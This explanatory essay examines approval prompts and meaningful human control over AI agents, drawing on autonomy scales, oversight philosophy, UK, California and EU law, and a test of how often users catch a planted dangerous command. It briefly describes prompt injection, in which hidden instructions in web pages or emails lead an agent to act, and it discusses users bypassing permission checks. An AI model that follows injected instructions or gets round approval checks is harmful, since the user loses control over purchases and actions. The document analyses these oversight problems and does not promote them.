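# User control and approval steps in AI products

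## What a final approval decides and what it leaves to the system

An approval step is a point where an AI system waits for its user to allow or refuse an action it has proposed. The on-screen message, called the approval prompt, names the action (buy this ticket, send this email, delete these files) and offers yes and no buttons. Google and OpenAI both build such steps into the products that act on a user's behalf, and both cite them when telling customers who is in charge. How much the user decides depends on how much the system has already decided.

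An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment service. While a chatbot answers a question about flights with text, an agent can open a travel site, type in the passenger's name and pay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines agents as software built around one or more AI models that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. The environment is often an ordinary web page. OpenAI explains that its agent uses screenshots of a browser window to click buttons and fill out forms.

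AI agents are now widely available. In November 2026, Google made its agent, Tasks in Gemini, free in six countries (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). The agent launched in May as Gemini Spark, and the November update lets it phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026). Booking.com's agent, Lola, books trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, September 2026).

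### The stages behind one "Confirm" button

Suppose a traveller in Los Angeles asks an assistant to book a flight to New York for a conference in March, "nothing too expensive". The assistant finds 240 fares, compares six and presents one above a "Confirm" button. The button comes near the end of a decision process, which consists of reading the goal, gathering information, finding options, ranking them, choosing one and carrying out the choice.

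Interpreting the user's goal is harder than it looks. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek piece on AI travel agents, points out that a vague request has to become specific dates and booking conditions before anyone can reserve a seat. Even an instruction to stay within company policy leaves open whose policy applies. In this request, it is unclear whether "for the conference" means arriving the night before, and whether "nothing too expensive" means the cheapest seat or anything under $400. The assistant can ask, but if it guesses instead, it rules out some fares before comparing any.

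The system also chooses where to look and what to disclose while looking. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the help page for the agent under its earlier name, Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's name, contact details, files and preferences with them. Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing, and Google advises users to review the plan at that point. If a product asks for approval only at the purchase, the traveller cannot review the plan before browsing begins, and refusing the purchase does not retrieve the details that the travel sites already have.

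Outsiders also shape this stage. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An assistant that respects the ban cannot buy a United seat, even if the flight suits the traveller well. If the approval prompt shows her a single fare on another airline, she cannot tell whether the ban affected the choice.

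The cut from 240 fares to six is the largest single reduction in the process, and the traveller sees neither the 234 discarded fares nor the rule used to discard them. Much of this is harmless, since many of the 240 will be the same flight at slightly different prices from different sellers. But a rule that drops every departure from a second airport could remove the best flight of the day.

Ranking the six fares requires putting a dollar value on the traveler's time. Suppose fare A costs $310 and takes nine hours and ten minutes with a stop, while fare B costs $370 and takes five and a half hours nonstop. Fare B saves three hours and forty minutes for an extra $60, or about $16 an hour. A traveler who values her time at more than that should take B. An assistant that presents A has in effect assumed that she values it at less, and a prompt that shows only A doesn't reveal that assumption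 to her.

She does decide whether to buy fare A. After she clicks, the assistant fills in the airline's forms, which still involve small choices: which stored card to use, whether to add a checked bag, and whether to leave the travel insurance box ticked. A careful approval prompt lists these choices; if it doesn't, the assistant makes them too.

### One bit against 7.9

Information theory offers a rough way to measure the two contributions in bits. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two options carries one bit, and picking one fare out of 240 carries about 7.9. Cutting the 240 fares to six accounts for 5.3 of those bits, and choosing among the six accounts for the other 2.6. The traveller's yes or no carries at most one bit.

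A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. The average falls to about 0.29 bits per answer for a user who approves 95 of every 100 proposals, and to zero for a user who approves all of them.

In principle, a few more questions would be enough to find the fare the traveller wants. Eight yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 256, so eight would be enough for 240 fares, provided that each question split the remaining list roughly in half ("Nonstop only?", "Landing before noon?"). But each refusal of a "Confirm" prompt removes only one fare, leaving 239, then 238, and the traveller will give up long before she reaches fare B.

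The measure has serious gaps. It ignores stakes, though the one bit that decides whether the traveller owes an airline $310 or nothing may matter more to her than the other 7.9 bits together. It treats the 240 fares as equally likely choices, when most travellers would consider only a handful. It leaves out the information in her request. If she had written "nonstop, landing before noon, under $400", she would have done much of the sorting before the assistant began. It also leaves out the fares the assistant never found and whether she understood what she was approving. The one-bit figure is best read as the most a click can express, and it is a poor measure of control as a whole.

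### What a last-moment veto secures

Final approval matters most just before an action the user cannot undo, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket, permanently deleting something or emailing an employer. Nearly everything before that step can be redone. A traveller who wrongly refuses a good fare loses a few minutes and perhaps a few dollars, but if the assistant wrongly buys a bad one, she loses the fare. A veto just before the irreversible step lets her prevent the larger loss. It also takes little expertise, because she can notice that the ticket is for the wrong week without knowing how the assistant searched.

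The veto also works whether the error comes from a misread date, a software fault or an attack, because all three lead to the same approval prompt. The attack that most worries the companies is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to read and follow. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a launch post it now labels outdated, that explicit confirmation before consequential actions reduces the risk of harm from such attacks. That seems right, as long as the approval prompt accurately describes what is about to happen. Approving one purchase gives little protection if the agent can then make another without asking.

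Payment companies have started to work on this weakness. On 12 November 2026 Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to booking platforms, announced with Mastercard and two smaller firms that an agent had searched for, booked and paid for a real flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the specific booking and the amount, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction. If the two did not match, the payment would not go through, and any further purchase would need a new approval. The agent never saw the card number. This was a demonstration, and the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the price, but the design gives the user's veto the effect the user expects. Google takes a simpler approach with its shopping agent, promising in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* that it will buy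 only after the user has confirmed the purchase and the shipping details.

People seem to want a check at this point. Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, told Mills that consumers require much more trust once they commit money. He has a commercial interest here, but the observation is unsurprising.

A final approval protects the traveller only against errors that show in the prompt, such as a wrong city, date or price. The prompt doesn't show Fare B. She also has to read the prompt to catch an error, and she becomes less likely to do so as prompts pile up. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue.

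### User control and nominal approval

*User control* is the extent to which a user's informed choices change what the system does. Suppose the traveller had told the assistant, before it ranked the fares, that she would pay $60 to save an afternoon. She had some control over the ranking if the assistant would then have shown her fare B, but none if it would still have shown her fare A, however many steps she approved. Her choices must be informed because she cannot influence the ranking with a preference she doesn't know she can state.

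*Nominal approval* is an approval step at which bad actions get through almost as often as good ones. Suppose that over a year a user meets 100 sound proposals and 100 bad ones, and approves 97 of the sound ones. If she also approves 94 of the bad ones, her approval is nominal. If she approves only 15 of them, the step is doing real work. The definition looks at results, so neither a well-written prompt nor a conscientious user settles the question alone. (The law has a standard of its own, meaningful human involvement, for when a person and not only a machine has taken a decision.)

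An approval step can pass this test and still give the user little control. Our traveller might catch every wrong date an assistant proposes and never learn that a nonstop flight was available for $60 more. Conversely, someone who has given clear instructions in advance may control the outcome closely without approving anything at the end.

Designers were thinking about user control long before AI agents. The international usability standard ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), lists controllability as one of seven principles for interaction between a person and a system. Broadly, a controllable system lets the user set the pace and order of the interaction. The recommendations on controllability cover interruption by the user, flexibility, and individualization, which was a separate principle in the 2006 edition. ISO confirmed the 2020 text in 2025, so it remains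 in force.

Controllability in this sense overlaps with user control but falls short of it. The principle developed around software in which the user performs the task and the program responds, so controlling the interaction gave her most of the control over the result. With an agent, she can control the interaction without controlling the result. The traveller can pause the assistant, resume it and rearrange its screen, but none of this changes how it ranks the fares. ISO notes that the document does not cover the specifics of artificial intelligence features.

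The companies' descriptions stay closer to the older idea. OpenAI told users of its agent in 2025 that "you're always in control", and explained that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for the Australian launch, says "Spark always operates under your direction". It explains that users choose whether to turn Spark on and which apps it connects to, and that Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends emails. Google's help page uses the heading "You're in control" for instructions on how to stop the agent or take over its browser. The weakest version is in Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), where "Control" means that an automation begins with the user's command and ends when the task does.

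In the travel industry, "control" can even refer to the airline's control rather than the user's. According to FinWave Japan, Jordan said of the Travelport demonstration that airlines need not give up control over sales and payment to sell through agents.

Some of the controls these companies offer do affect the earlier stages. App connections in Tasks in Gemini are off until the user turns them on, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, and an agent cannot use a mailbox it has no access to. OpenAI's users could interrupt a task to change its instructions. An earlier Google product, Gemini Agent, made a plan that the user could revise by typing a request, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, although the next screen also offered a "Confirm all" button. None of these descriptions includes a commitment to show which options the agent discarded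 or how it weighed the ones it kept.

### Five roles for the user

Researchers have graded the division of labour between people and machines since the 1970s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes the usual starting point, a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. At level 3, in VentureBeat's summary, the computer narrows the options to a few and the human picks one. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Unlike a "Confirm" button, level 6 treats silence as approval.

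Feng and colleagues rebuilt the scale for AI agents around the user's role. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels. Their running example is a research report on the economics of generative AI. Applied to the trip, the levels are as follows.

| User's role | How the booking goes | What the traveller can do |
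|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | She searches for flights herself. The assistant suggests search terms and summarises fare conditions when she asks. | She plans the work and makes every choice that involves a preference. |
| Collaborator (level 2) | They split the work. The assistant collects fares into a shared list while she checks which airport is nearer the venue. | She edits the plan and the list directly, and can take over the assistant's part at any time. |
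| Consultant (level 3) | The assistant leads, and asks her along the way whether saving nearly four hours is worth $60. | She answers questions, pauses the work and requests changes by message. She may have no way to take over. |
| Approver (level 4) | The assistant searches, compares and selects alone, then presents fare A for confirmation. | She can specify in advance which actions need approval. After that she supplies passwords and says yes or no. |
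| Observer (level 5) | The assistant buys the ticket and records the purchase. | She can read the log and use an emergency off-switch. |

The 240-fare example is a level 4 booking. At both level 4 and level 3, the assistant contacts the traveller during the task and may show her a plan, but the levels differ in what it asks. In Feng and colleagues' example of formatting a research report, a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent may first ask what the user wants from the report. For the trip, asking the traveller one question about price and time before the ranking would help her more than adding "Confirm" buttons after it.

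Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, as does *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's definitions. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also see limits to user involvement, since users who cannot follow complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They think the approver role suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, where automation saves the user effort and a mistake does little harm. Choosing a flight fits that description fairly well for someone with a free afternoon and a flexible budget, but badly for someone who will miss the opening session if the connection runs late. The assistant may lack the information to tell these users apart. Feng and colleagues list keeping users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping"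 as an open problem of the approver role.

The scale measures how much human involvement an agent needs to finish its work, which is different from how much control the user has. To place an agent on the scale, Feng and colleagues propose running it alone on a set of tasks, then with a person who only approves or rejects, then with progressively more help, until its success rate reaches a threshold. But a user who answers forty prompts about trivial steps is heavily involved and may change nothing that she cares about.

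Real products also span several levels. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that preceded ChatGPT agent, at level 2. In Gemini Spark, the user acts like a collaborator when she takes over the browser and like an approver when she confirms purchases. When she schedules a task to run on its own, she can come close to being an observer without the off-switch. Google warns that she may be unable to stop an unintended action if the schedule runs while she is offline.

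## Judging whether a person's involvement is meaningful

The number of approval steps in a product does not show whether the person answering them has any real say. Philosophers and lawmakers were working on this problem before AI agents went on sale. The philosophers were thinking mostly about weapons, and the lawmakers mostly about decisions affecting job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants. They did not write their tests for a traveller buying her own plane ticket, but a designer can turn most of the tests into plain questions about a product.

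### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and adds that no definition is generally accepted.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply a standard for meaningful involvement. It first argues that being "in the loop" is not enough, a criticism that fits the "Confirm" button rather well. A person can influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. She may also lack the information or the options to do anything except react. The paper quotes an earlier description of such a task: "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

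They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Their clearest example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good answers, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results alone therefore don't establish tracking. To test for it, someone has to change the thing that ought to matter and see whether the output changes.

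The traveller's willingness to pay $60 for a free afternoon is one such test, since the assistant should switch from fare A to fare B once she states it. A designer can test the assistant's response to facts in the same way, by moving the conference's opening session three hours earlier and checking whether the assistant drops the fares whose flights now land too late.

A system can also track narrow reasons but miss broad ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci: a self-driving car responds correctly to every reason to slow down, merge or yield, but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. An assistant could likewise book a flight with the right date, airport and price, but with a connection so tight that the traveller is likely to miss the session she is flying to attend.

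Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. On their account, a system can be under meaningful human control when it follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and not those of the person operating it. They also accept that a system under control may pursue bad goals. An assistant that reliably steers travellers towards the fares that earn its maker the most commission might therefore pass, with the company as the human in control. One could reply that the company's reasons are not the *relevant* ones, but that is a moral judgement, and the condition gives no basis for making it. Anyone judging user control needs to ask more narrowly whether the product responds to this user's reasons.

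Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. In their military example, nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

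Suppose a company's engineers know that its AI travel assistant often misreads overnight layovers, and a traveller knows that she will have to live with whatever ticket she approves. If nobody tells her about the layover problem, the person who feels responsible for the booking lacks the knowledge she needs to check it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators should check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers should not make this checking unduly difficult. The company could start by listing the assistant's common errors on a help page.

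### Four conditions for the person who checks

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the individual overseer. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three together make her morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also wants to do the job.

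*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that rates university applications may only need to be free to disregard its ratings. Sterz and colleagues contrast causal power with "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, such as a broken stop button or input that the workplace ignores by default. A "Cancel" button would be a pseudo-option if the agent then placed the same order through another site.

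People may sense when they lack a real choice. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern feelings rather than performance, but a user who feels this way has little reason to read the next approval prompt closely.

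A person has *epistemic access* when she knows enough about the situation to act well in it. She needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would do, but her knowledge need not be perfect. For example, a traveller deciding whether to approve a fare should probably know what happens if she refuses, because her answer will depend on whether the assistant would search again or the fare would lapse.

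She may also need to know how far to trust the assistant in general. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that when a British official relies substantially on an AI recommendation, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The paper builds on the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which an education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time. The teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and he had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The legal duty is mild, because courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought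 its inquiries sufficient. But Diplock's two tests work well for checking an approval prompt. For example, "Buy this ticket?" is the wrong question if the traveller's real choice is between two tickets.

*Self-control* means that a person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. On their account, the oversight is then ineffective because of the job, not because of a fault in the overseer. Approval fatigue is also a problem of self-control, as is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, which grows as the machine gets more reliable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly stresses stimulating work and autonomy for professional overseers. That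 advice is hard to apply to a shopping app, where few users would want stimulating approval prompts, and showing fewer prompts is more practical.

*Fitting intentions* means that she wants to do the checking properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both invite the strongest candidates and guard against unfair scores, two duties that can conflict. They also warn that accountability can backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let bad outputs stand. A user checking her own agent may mainly want to be finished when the prompt appears, even though she would seem to meet this condition automatically because it's her trip. An app that puts two more screens behind "No" than behind "Yes" gives her the same incentive to let a bad output stand as the report gives the overseer.

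Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. Their conditions describe only the reviewer's position, so a designer has to separately measure her catch rate, the share of bad actions she refuses.

### Legal definitions in California, the UK and the EU

Lawmakers have less room for degrees, because a company needs to know whether a set of duties applies to it. In California those duties cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about consumers. A business escapes them if there is human involvement, which has three parts:

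- The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Critics asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to add a requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency declined in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to public comments, saying that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. On that reading, a reviewer who gets four seconds per case has not been involved, whatever her formal authority. The agency also replied that reviewers need not examine *all* information, and that the rules cover AI agents when a business uses them to make significant decisions about consumers.

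Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must give that person safeguards, including ways to contest the decision. Huq dates these safeguards to 5 February 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains what makes a person's involvement "meaningful" in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM). A reviewer should assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take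 into account the data behind the decision. The review must happen for every decision, before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions with no human involvement. The organisation must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile.

This guidance is a consultation draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as groundwork for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The ICO was also collecting evidence on AI agents until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), so its views on agents may change.

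The EU has its own restriction on solely automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR, and it can be expensive to breach. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects it to an €825 million fine for Uber. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

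- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues match the items on the list to their own conditions. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting require epistemic access. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent on the list. They find the list uneven because it includes one bias and leaves out many others, and they point out that it covers the system's output but not its input. An overseer who never learns what data the system received may have trouble seeing that the output is wrong.

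Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so companies will need to check the amended text for their start date. An assistant that books holidays would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

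### The "red" candidates

The most detailed test of these definitions so far has been in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined more than 30 employers, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* says the project ran from March 2025 to January 2026. Most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

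One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every rating and every candidate's answers, and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated because the manager had the authority and information to decide otherwise but didn't consider whether the ratings were right. It finds meaningful involvement in a contrasting example, where a recruiter goes through all the candidates' scores, profiles and answers, also has their CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

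In a single hiring round, the same manager's decision can therefore count as human for the green candidate and automated for the red one. The ICO says employers can either make the involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Many employers may already be in the second group. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

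The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, thinks the whole approach is too narrow. Its response to the ICO's draft objected that the rules leave a loophole for "a human pressing a button while the ADM makes all the meaningful decisions" (EPIC, 2026). This seems too pessimistic about the draft itself, because the red candidates are exactly such a case and the ICO put them inside the rules. The objection is more plausible as a prediction about how companies will behave. The employer makes the first judgement about whether its own manager was meaningfully involved, and most of the employers the ICO examined judged wrongly in their own favour. Rejected candidates also cannot see how long anyone looked at their answers.

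The UK rules also give employers an incentive to keep human review brief. Huq points out that the safeguards no longer apply once there is meaningful involvement, even if the AI materially influenced the result. An employer can therefore avoid the duties by adding a reviewer, and it saves the most if the reviewer is quick. Critics of the California rules made a similar complaint, and said that businesses had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The California agency answered that a business cannot exempt itself by certifying that the rules don't apply to it. That is legally correct, but it helps only if someone checks. Following the ICO's advice to keep a record of how the human was involved would at least give an investigator some evidence to examine.

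### From deciding about others to deciding for oneself

Nearly all of this law concerns organisations that make decisions about other people, such as when a hiring manager does the review and a candidate bears the result. When a traveller approves a purchase by her own AI agent, she fills both roles, and the legal consequences mostly disappear. She doesn't gain a right to safeguards by approving the purchase without reading the details.

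The company's choice of fare could be a decision about the traveller. The ICO gives the example of a video service that recommends programmes based on a person's viewing history. It considers the choice of programme solely automated but usually not significant enough for the rules to apply. A suggested fare seems similar. However, the ICO lists dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers among the effects on people's choices that may be significant. If an assistant used a traveller's profile to show her more expensive tickets, the company would have a weaker case for saying the rules don't apply.

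A user is also morally entitled to be careless with her own money in a way that a hiring manager is not with a stranger's application. If she has better things to do, approving a $12 taxi without reading the prompt is a reasonable use of her time. Approving without reading becomes a problem when the stakes rise without her noticing, or when the company cites her click as proof that she was in charge.

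The ICO expects employers to train their managers, but a consumer gets no training, so the product has to give her the understanding she needs on the screen and in a few seconds. Some users are themselves in the organisation's position. For example, a small business owner whose agent sorts job applications owes the applicants everything described above.

What carries over is the content of the tests. Put to a product in which people approve their own agent's actions, they come to something like this:

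| Question | A bad answer | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Would the proposal change if the user's reasons changed? | A hurried user and a thrifty one get the same fare. | Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) |
| Does her answer change what happens? | She cancels, and the agent orders the item elsewhere. | Causal power (Sterz and colleagues); the authority requirement in California |
| Can she see what she needs to judge the proposal, including where the system tends to fail? | The prompt shows a price and nothing about layovers. | Epistemic access; the duty to inquire (Huq) |
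| Does she have the time and attention to use it? | The prompt is her fortieth of the morning. | Self-control; California's duty to analyse the output |
| Does the check come before the action, every time? | She gets a receipt. | The ICO's draft guidance |
| Does one person both know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its effects? | The engineers know, and the user pays. | Tracing |

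The table omits fitting intentions because a product team can do little about them directly, except make "No" as easy to press as "Yes".

### Choices made in advance

The philosophers and the regulator seem to contradict each other on the role of design. Recruiters often help set up a scoring tool, for instance by choosing how much weight it gives to adaptability. The ICO holds that this does not count as involvement in the resulting decisions, because design happens long before anyone decides about a real applicant and so cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome. Under the tracking condition, however, people can keep control of a system through good design beforehand.

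The same dispute arose in the weapons debate. Some writers insisted that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argued that commanders could keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the event in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander who doesn't understand the weapon can follow every step and still fail the tracing condition.

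Baum and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. Their example is a "secretary agent" that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the benefit of having the agent, and if she only reviews broad patterns, her oversight is too coarse to protect what she cares about. They propose that she set out in advance the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must come back to her. She would then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. This counts as tracking in their sense, provided that the agent's behaviour changes when the instructions change.

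Baum and colleagues describe how advance instructions can go wrong. Over a week, a research leader's agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away happen to be students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have agreed to that, and no single refusal would have alerted her. They therefore want advance instructions to supplement later intervention and inspection, not replace them.

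Much of the conflict comes from the two sides' different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to know whether human reasons govern a system and whether someone can answer for it. The ICO wants to know whether a person considered the individual applicant before the employer rejected her. A scoring model could pass the first test and fail the second. The ICO's stated reason is still too strong, since the weight a recruiter gives to adaptability plainly affects who gets rejected. But the recruiter cannot respond in advance to something unusual in one applicant's answers, and that seems a better reason for the same conclusion.

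The ICO accepts that a person can make some decisions in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software turns away the others, the ICO regards each refusal as the shop's decision, because the software only applied a simple rule. It contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent. The distinction depends less on when the human acted than on how much the human left for the system to evaluate. An instruction such as "Never book a flight that lands after noon" leaves the system almost nothing to evaluate, while "Book something convenient" leaves it nearly everything, even if the user typed it a minute ago.

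### Three cases

*The rejected candidate.* Suppose 300 people apply and the tool rates 180 of them red. At five seconds each, the manager gets through the red ratings in 15 minutes. At four minutes each, which is still fast for a set of written answers, they would take 12 hours. The manager has causal power and could have had epistemic access, but cannot realistically give each case the attention it needs. The involvement fails California's second requirement because nobody analysed the output, and it fails the UK test for the reason the ICO gave. The tracking test can be run as an experiment by giving an excellent set of answers a red rating and checking whether the manager notices. If the manager doesn't, no reason in the application could have changed the result.

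In the trip purchase, the traveller's click on fare A is meaningful involvement in the payment, as long as she reads the prompt and a refusal stops the purchase. Her involvement in choosing the fare is slight and would fail California's second requirement, because she has no other information to compare with the assistant's proposal unless she repeats the search herself. A company that describes the click simply as "user approval" is claiming that she was meaningfully involved in both decisions.

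Suppose the traveller lets the assistant buy flights without asking, up to a limit of $400 each. When it passes over a $420 ticket, that decision is hers, just as the decision to refuse the payment card is the shop's. The limit also works while she is asleep or offline and could not answer a prompt. But it sets only a maximum price. If the assistant buys fare A at $310 when fare B was available at $370, it has chosen between them by its own evaluation, since the limit allowed both.

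To control even the ceiling, she needs to know whether the $400 includes baggage fees and whether it applies to each ticket or to the whole month. If the limit is per ticket, the assistant could spend $1,170 on three $390 flights without triggering it, the same problem as with the secretary agent. She can run the tracking test in about a minute by lowering the limit to $300 and repeating the request. If the assistant still buys fare A, the setting is a pseudo-option, however prominently the app displays it.

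## Measuring whether approval prompts catch bad actions

A traveller can approve a bad booking despite having the authority, information and time to refuse it. Finding out how often people do this requires observing them. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. These agents can ask for approval dozens of times a day, and their makers can count users' responses.

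### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such prompts, cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

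The approval rate depends on both how many requests are bad and how well the user identifies them, so you can't work out either from the rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate, but on average she stops only about one bad action and approves the other 29.

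Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. When an agent improves, its users have less to refuse, so the rate rises even if they read prompts as carefully as before. The rate also omits actions that never reached a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The people with the least patience for prompts may therefore be underrepresented in the 97%. Claude Code users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but a plan may give them more to object to.

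### Planting a bad action

To separate the user's judgement from the quality of the requests, a tester has to know which actions are bad before the user answers. The simplest way is to plant a bad action in otherwise ordinary work, without telling the user, and record whether they refuse it. The share of planted actions that users refuse gives an estimate of the catch rate. Companies test their own staff in much the same way with fake phishing emails.

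Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, conducted in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

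Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each proposed action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

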